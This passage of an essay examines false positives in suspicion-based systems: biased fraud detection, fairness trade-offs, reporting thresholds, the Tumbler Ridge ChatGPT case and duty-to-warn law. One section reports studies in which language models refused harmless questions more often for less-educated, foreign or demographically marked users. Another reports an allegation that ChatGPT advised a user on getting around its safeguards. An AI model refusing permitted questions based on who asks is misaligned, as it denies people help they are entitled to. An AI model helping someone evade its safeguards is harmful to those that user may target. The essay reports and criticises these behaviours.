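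Both schemes look like good value at first if money recovered is the only measure. That measure counts innocent people who pay as successes, and nobody labels their cases as errors. A fraud model trained on these records would learn to classify similar people as likely to be guilty.

American tax audits show that a racial disparity can arise even where nobody records race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from their names and where they lived, and found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. An important cause was that, among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited Black claimants at a much higher rate than others.

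An audit rate counts justified audits as well as mistaken ones, so the disparity alone doesn't show that the audits were mistaken. The researchers therefore simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Concentrating on wrongly claimed credits did tend to raise their rates, as did minimising the share of audits that find nothing wrong.

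The second of those goals is the same as precision. A small mistake in a low earner's credit claim can be easy to predict, while a business owner's hidden income may be harder to find but worth far more. An agency that aims for a high hit rate will therefore prefer to audit the low earner. Precision is a sensible way to protect innocent people, but it counts finding a £50 error and finding a £50,000 fraud as equal successes. In 2023 the IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity, and the agency said it would substantially cut the number of audits focused on the credit.

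### A model that Amsterdam tried to make fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation (Guo, Geiger and Braun, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2025). The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and left out nationality, gender and age. The model used 15 other characteristics and data from about 3,400 past investigations.

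The first version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Leaving out nationality wasn't enough, because other characteristics can partly reveal it. The developers then changed how heavily different cases counted in training, and the disparity largely disappeared in their tests.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the model that November.

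Amsterdam found the problem in a pilot and stopped, whereas the Dutch tax authority had used its model to judge people for years. Opponents of such models can still point out that a careful and well-meaning city failed. The reversal also shows that a correction tuned on old cases may not hold for new applicants, so someone has to keep measuring after launch. Caseworkers also have biases of their own, which ending the project did not remove.

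### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam had to define "fair" before it could test for fairness. Two common definitions are usually incompatible. One requires a flag to be equally reliable for every group, and the other requires innocent people in every group to run the same risk of being flagged.

Suppose a detector judges two groups of 10,000 people. It catches 80% of fraud in both, and half of its flags are correct in both. The only difference is that 10% of the first group commit fraud and 5% of the second:

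| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Innocent people flagged | 800 | 400 |
| All innocent people | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 4.2% |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. To lower the first group's false alarm rate to 4.2% while still catching 80% of its fraud, the detector would have to flag only about 379 innocent people there. Then 68% of its flags in the first group would be correct, compared with 50% in the second, and an investigator would have reason to treat a flag in the second group as weaker evidence.

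Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, expressed the conflict as an equation that every detector has to satisfy:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

If a detector has the same precision and detection rate for two groups but their base rates of fraud differ, its false positive rates must differ too, unless it makes no false accusations or catches nobody. Even if fraud is as rare as 2 in 10,000 in one group and 1 in 10,000 in the other, both false positive rates would be tiny, but the first group's would be about double the second's.

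Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The first of their three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are guilty. The second is that guilty people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that innocent people do too. All three can hold only if both groups have the same proportion of guilty people or the scores predict guilt perfectly.

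The main step of the proof is short. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate. It is also a mixture of the average scores of its guilty and innocent members:

base rate = base rate × guilty average + (1 − base rate) × innocent average

If both groups have the same guilty average and the same innocent average, only one base rate solves this equation, so both groups must have that base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where the guilty average is 1 and the innocent average is 0.

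Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who didn't reoffend within two years, the software had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Each side used a legitimate standard of fairness, but the software couldn't have met both because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

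Some scholars conclude that unequal false positive rates are a poor sign of unfairness. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the rates depend on how risk varies within each group, so they can differ even when the same standard applies to everyone. Equalizing them can mean flagging lower-risk people in one group while ignoring higher-risk people in the other. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor that reads the marks seems perfectly fair, yet its error rates can differ between two rooms of people with different coins.

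Hellman disagrees in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal reliability concerns what an official ought to believe about a person, while error rates bear on how the official ought to treat them. On that view, a large gap in error rates suggests that one group's innocent members bear more of the burden of protecting everyone. This is closer to the problem in the benefits cases, since an innocent family that was flagged gets little comfort from learning that its flag was as reliable as other people's.

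Hedden's argument also assumes that the marks on the coins are correct. A fraud team has no such marks and knows only about fraud that someone found. If two groups commit fraud equally often but investigators check one of them twice as much, the records will show about twice as much fraud in that group. A detector could then look perfectly calibrated against the records while overstating that group's risk. The equations still hold, but the base rate used in them may partly reflect whom investigators suspected in the past.

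The conflict is also milder in practice than the theorems might suggest. Bell, Bynum and colleagues found in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that if people accept small differences between groups, many models can come close to satisfying several measures at once. This works best when base rates are fairly similar. Better detectors also help. If the detector in the table had 90% precision, the false positive rates would be 1.0% and 0.5%. The first group would still face twice the risk, but the detector would flag about 700 fewer of its innocent members.

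### Do language models suspect some users more than others?

A language model can't see who is asking, but users often reveal something about themselves, and their spelling or dialect may reveal more. Researchers can test whether this information affects the model's response by asking the same question many times and changing only the description of the user.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara asked ordinary test questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of the questions without a biography, and nearly 11% when the biography described someone with little formal education who wasn't a native English speaker. It also refused some questions on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although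 it answered them correctly for other users.

Answering a school-level question about nuclear power does almost nothing to help someone cause harm, whoever asks. Nationality and education are also very weak evidence of intent, because nearly everyone in any country who asks such a question is innocent. So the refusals denied these users an answer without making anyone safer, even if some may have come from a wish to protect the user rather than from distrust.

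Li, Chen and Saphra found similar effects in an older model, GPT-3.5, in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024). The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user's biography described someone young, female or Asian American. Even support for a particular American football team changed the refusal rate, which suggests that the model was reacting to loose associations rather than anything relevant to harm.

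Dialect can affect how a model judges people even when they give no biographical details. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge an imaginary defendant who had written the text. None of the texts contained evidence about a crime. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the speakers of standard American English. The experiment measured verdicts, not refusals, but a monitor that estimates a user's intent from a conversation makes a similar kind of judgement.

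In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI varied the user's name and found no overall difference in the quality of ChatGPT's answers between groups. Where a name did change the answer, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. A name reveals much less about someone than a biography stating their education and nationality, which may partly explain why this study found a smaller problem than research using such biographies. The study also looked at ordinary conversations, in which refusals are rare.

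Much less is known about languages other than English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and found that the field concentrates heavily on English. A filter that handles a language poorly may miss real threats in it, or flag harmless messages because of a few alarming words when it can't interpret the rest.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. They also tested the models themselves, while Fable's users complain mostly about separate filters. A developer could run the biography test on those filters at little expense. If all the questions were harmless, any difference between users would be a difference in false positives.

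## How sure must an agent be before it acts, and what should it do?

A gatekeeper who suspects someone can be wrong in two ways, and how sure they need to be depends on how the costs of the two errors compare. Let p be the probability that the requester is malicious, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it does damage only if the requester is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

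p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, and 1% if a missed harm is 99 times worse.

The flagged help-desk caller has a 0.9% probability of being malicious. Suppose an impostor would do £10,000 of damage, and calling back an innocent caller would waste about £10 of the caller's and the agent's time. Missing an impostor is then 1,000 times worse than checking needlessly, so calling back is justified when the probability of malice is above about 0.1%, and the agent should do it. Reporting an innocent caller to the police might do £500 of harm. Missing an impostor is only 20 times worse than that, so the threshold for reporting is about 4.8%, and the agent shouldn't make a report.

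Both thresholds compare acting with doing nothing. A gatekeeper who has several options should choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that the callback stops 98% of impostors, as in the earlier example, and that a police report would prevent 99% of the damage:

| Response | Cost if the caller is innocent | Damage left if the caller is malicious | Expected cost at 0.9% | Expected cost at 90% |
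|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £10,000 | £90 | £9,000 |
| Call back | £10 | £200 | £12 | £181 |
| Report to the police | £500 | £100 | £496 | £140 |

Reporting is better than doing nothing once the agent is more than 4.8% sure, but it is better than calling back only above about 83%. An agent that has a good light check available must therefore be more certain before choosing any harsher response.

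The callback also produces evidence. If the caller fails it, the probability of malice rises from 0.9% to about 31%, because 98% of impostors fail and only 2% of employees do. Refusing the reset is then enough to protect the account, so a report would have to be justified by what the caller might do elsewhere.

### Why the numbers are hard to agree on

Mistakes harm different people. A company that sets its own threshold is hurt directly when an annoyed customer leaves, but a stranger's injury affects it only through the law, its reputation or the consciences of its staff. People it wrongly reports have no say in the threshold.

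There is also no agreement on how much weight to give privacy or a life. OpenAI has said that referring users to the police too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that is suing the company. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that governments should ask AI companies for more openness instead of more referrals.

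When the possible harm is very large, following the formula can require more than any police force could do. If a missed massacre is 100,000 times worse than a needless police visit, the threshold is 0.001%, and officers should be willing to visit almost 100,000 innocent people to reach one attacker. The arithmetic is correct for a single visit, but it holds for many visits only if the last does no more harm than the first. Officers would soon have no time for anything else, and people would stop confiding in anyone who might report them.

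The probabilities are even less certain. The 0.9% figure came from a made-up base rate and error rates. A company that reads a violent conversation has to guess how many people who write such things go on to hurt someone, and it rarely learns what became of the users it didn't report. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, the gatekeeper can't tell whether it exceeds the 0.1% threshold for a callback. This uncertainty is a reason to choose responses that the gatekeeper can reverse and that reveal something new about the requester.

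### Responses between helping and calling the police

Each response gives something away to a malicious user and takes something from an innocent one:

| Response | What a malicious user learns | What it does to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | That the purpose matters | Takes a moment, may feel like an accusation |
| Give a narrower answer | Little, unless they compare several answers | Less help than they needed |
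| Require verification | Which credentials to obtain | Effort, less privacy, no access for people without documents |
| Slow down | That something caused concern | A delay, which can be serious in an emergency |
| Refuse | Roughly where the limit lies | No help, though they can rephrase or go elsewhere |
| Close the account | That the service has noticed them | Loss of access and perhaps of saved work |
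| Report to the police | Usually nothing until officers arrive | Fear, questioning and possibly a lasting record |

Asking the user a question is the gentlest response, but a malicious user can reply with a pretext. Asking helps most when the gatekeeper can check the reply, or when the user hasn't prepared for the question. Giving a narrower answer doesn't depend on the user's honesty, but the service should say that it has left something out, to avoid the problems that Fable 5's hidden limits caused.

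Verification suits cases where a request is acceptable if the person has permission, as in the access programmes for security testers. Delay is most useful against requests that rely on urgency. A bank that holds a payment overnight gives a scam victim time to talk to a relative, and an honest customer usually loses only a day.

Refusal blocks the immediate request but lets a persistent user find the limit by trial and error. Closing the account stops that, but the user loses access and the company can no longer see what they do. If they return under another name, the new account won't show their earlier requests. A police report is the hardest step to reverse, but officers can check facts that no AI company can, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour.

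OpenAI uses most of this range. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes refusals, answers that discuss violence without operational detail, and automated flags that trained staff review in context. If the reviewers find a serious violation, they aim to close all of the user's accounts, though the user can appeal. The company notifies law enforcement when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI doesn't automatically report users to the police for talking about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

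Human review can also err in the user's favour. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit claiming that OpenAI's tools flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons". OpenAI reportedly suspended his paid access and restored it after a person reviewed the case. According to the suit, police arrested him months later on charges that included communicating bomb threats. These are only allegations, but a good review process should uphold correct flags as well as overturn false positives.

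### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

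On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that about two dozen other people were injured. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account after the ban, and gave that account to the police.

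Nobody disputes that the account was flagged and banned, or that it was not reported to the police before the shootings. OpenAI confirmed that staff considered referring it to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The Wall Street Journal went further and reported that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police. Its headline said staff had "raised alarms". A police spokesman called that headline "somewhat misleading" and said that OpenAI contacted the police after the shootings (Lethbridge Herald, 2026).

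The reviewers' conclusions are in dispute, as is who overruled whom. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty people who were at the school followed in September, and the province of British Columbia has also sued. All the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. In the September complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.

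In one of those complaints, the plaintiff makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. No court has ruled on who is right. In The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), even a lawyer for the plaintiffs spoke of what his clients want "if the allegations of fact are proven true".

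ChatGPT's conduct is also disputed. The journalist Mark Follman reported in Mother Jones that the chatbot had discussed attacks with Van Rootselaar and advised her on getting around its safeguards. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he had read "significant portions" of her chats. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively, and counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 occasions when it suggested that she get professional help.

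Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can refuse 1,800 times and still give harmful answers at other times. The number of refusals suggests that the safeguards often worked, but so many refusals to one person are also a pattern that a record of each user's history could reveal. It is unclear how many came before the ban. Follman says OpenAI hasn't told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account, and the company says it didn't know of that account until after the attack.

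OpenAI also says that after several limited answers, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If this account is right, the limited answers denied her some help from ChatGPT but may have moved her conversations to a company that knew nothing about her.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the quoted chats sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court has yet to decide how much of the complete logs to release.

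### What OpenAI changed, and the danger of hindsight

In the letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

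According to the letter, OpenAI made some of these changes "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact dates and got no answer. The timing matters because a company that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to closed cases. If OpenAI changed its criteria before February, reviewing old bans might have brought this account back to someone's attention. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review of a year of flagged messages, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to the company's protocols, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026).

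The reviewers of the 2025 chats had to judge them alongside the chats of other people who wrote about violence, most of whom probably never hurt anyone. Suppose 10,000 flagged accounts looked equally alarming and one of their owners went on to kill. Before the attack, the probability that any given owner would kill was 0.01%. Anyone who knows about the attack will read that owner's chats as a warning and can easily forget the other 9,999 accounts.

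That doesn't show that OpenAI decided correctly. If a missed attack is 20,000 times worse than a needless police visit, the threshold is 0.005%, and the company should have reported all 10,000. If the attack is only 5,000 times worse, the threshold is 0.02%, and it should have reported none. Reasonable people could defend either ratio, and the real probability may have been far higher than 0.01%. A fair judgment of the decision depends on what the reviewers could see in June 2025 and how similar cases had turned out, neither of which the public knows yet.

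It is also impossible to know whether a report would have prevented the attack. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reported that local police already knew of Van Rootselaar. The chats might have given police what they needed to act, or might have made no difference.

But the old rule had a weakness that could be seen without hindsight. It required the danger to be imminent, and the attack came almost eight months after the ban. The rule would not cover someone likely to kill next year, however strong the evidence. The newer criteria make it easier to infer an imminent risk, but they still require one. When a danger is serious but distant, a company needs a response between a ban and a police report, such as a watch for new accounts or a way to reach someone who knows the user. OpenAI's April post says it would soon let adult users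 name a trusted contact who could be told when the user may need support.

### The duty to warn

American courts have faced a similar question about psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

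In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if they find, or by professional standards should find, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The therapists had objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court answered that therapists need only use reasonable skill, and that the psychologist in this case had predicted the violence.

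California later narrowed the duty by statute. A therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Requiring a threat and a victim reduces false positives, but it also excludes people who plan to attack strangers and name nobody.

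OpenAI argues that it has no such special duty, Bot Mutiny reports. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it also denies a duty to warn and says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A therapist knows the patient's name, has met them and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people and may know little about each beyond what they type. These differences are a good argument against a duty to detect every dangerous user, but a weaker one once trained staff have read a particular user's chats and discussed whether to call the police, because the company is then judging one person, as a therapist does. It is for the court to decide whether that comparison holds in law. The claim that ChatGPT helped the attacker is separate and could succeed or fail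 whatever the court decides about warnings.

A duty to warn can also backfire. Therapists argued in *Tarasoff* that patients would stop confiding violent thoughts if they expected a report, and so lose the treatment that might have calmed them. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Murder rates change for many reasons, so one estimate can't settle the matter. People also lose less when they stop confiding in a chatbot than when they leave a therapist, unless only the chatbot was urging them to get help.

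### Legal limits, notice and appeal

European law limits how far an organisation can act on suspicion alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

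Having a human sign off on a decision doesn't always avoid the rule. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score might therefore face the same argument.

The EU's AI Act goes further for crime. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit an offence if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A system that rated people as likely criminals because of their nationality and debts would be banned, while one that helped an officer assess a specific written threat probably wouldn't. This distinction fits the evidence from insider threat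 programmes, where preparations were a better guide to who would do harm than traits or misfortunes, which were of little use.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The article covers both past crimes and likely future ones, and suspicion is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". It is less clear how far the article applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

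The same law gives users of online platforms ways to challenge a decision. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that European users can dispute certain moderation decisions through an internal complaint, and mentions out-of-court dispute settlement. It also says OpenAI may warn users before taking further action.

A quick appeals process can justify banning users on much weaker evidence. Suppose that a wrongful ban costs an innocent user £200 if it is permanent and £20 if the company reverses it within a day, and that a missed harm costs £10,000. Quick appeals then lower the probability of harm needed to justify a ban from about 2% to 0.2%. This works only for people who know why they lost access and have time to object, so a notice should say what kind of rule the user broke and how to appeal, though it needn't describe the signal that led to the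 ban.

Users can't be given a chance to object before they are reported to the police, because telling a suspect about the report could ruin the investigation. American banks, for instance, are not allowed to tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. A reviewer therefore has to check the case before the report goes out. The reviewer needs to see the conversation as well as the score, and needs the authority to disagree with the score. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring benefit claims were in no position to disagree, because they didn't know why the model had flagged those claims.
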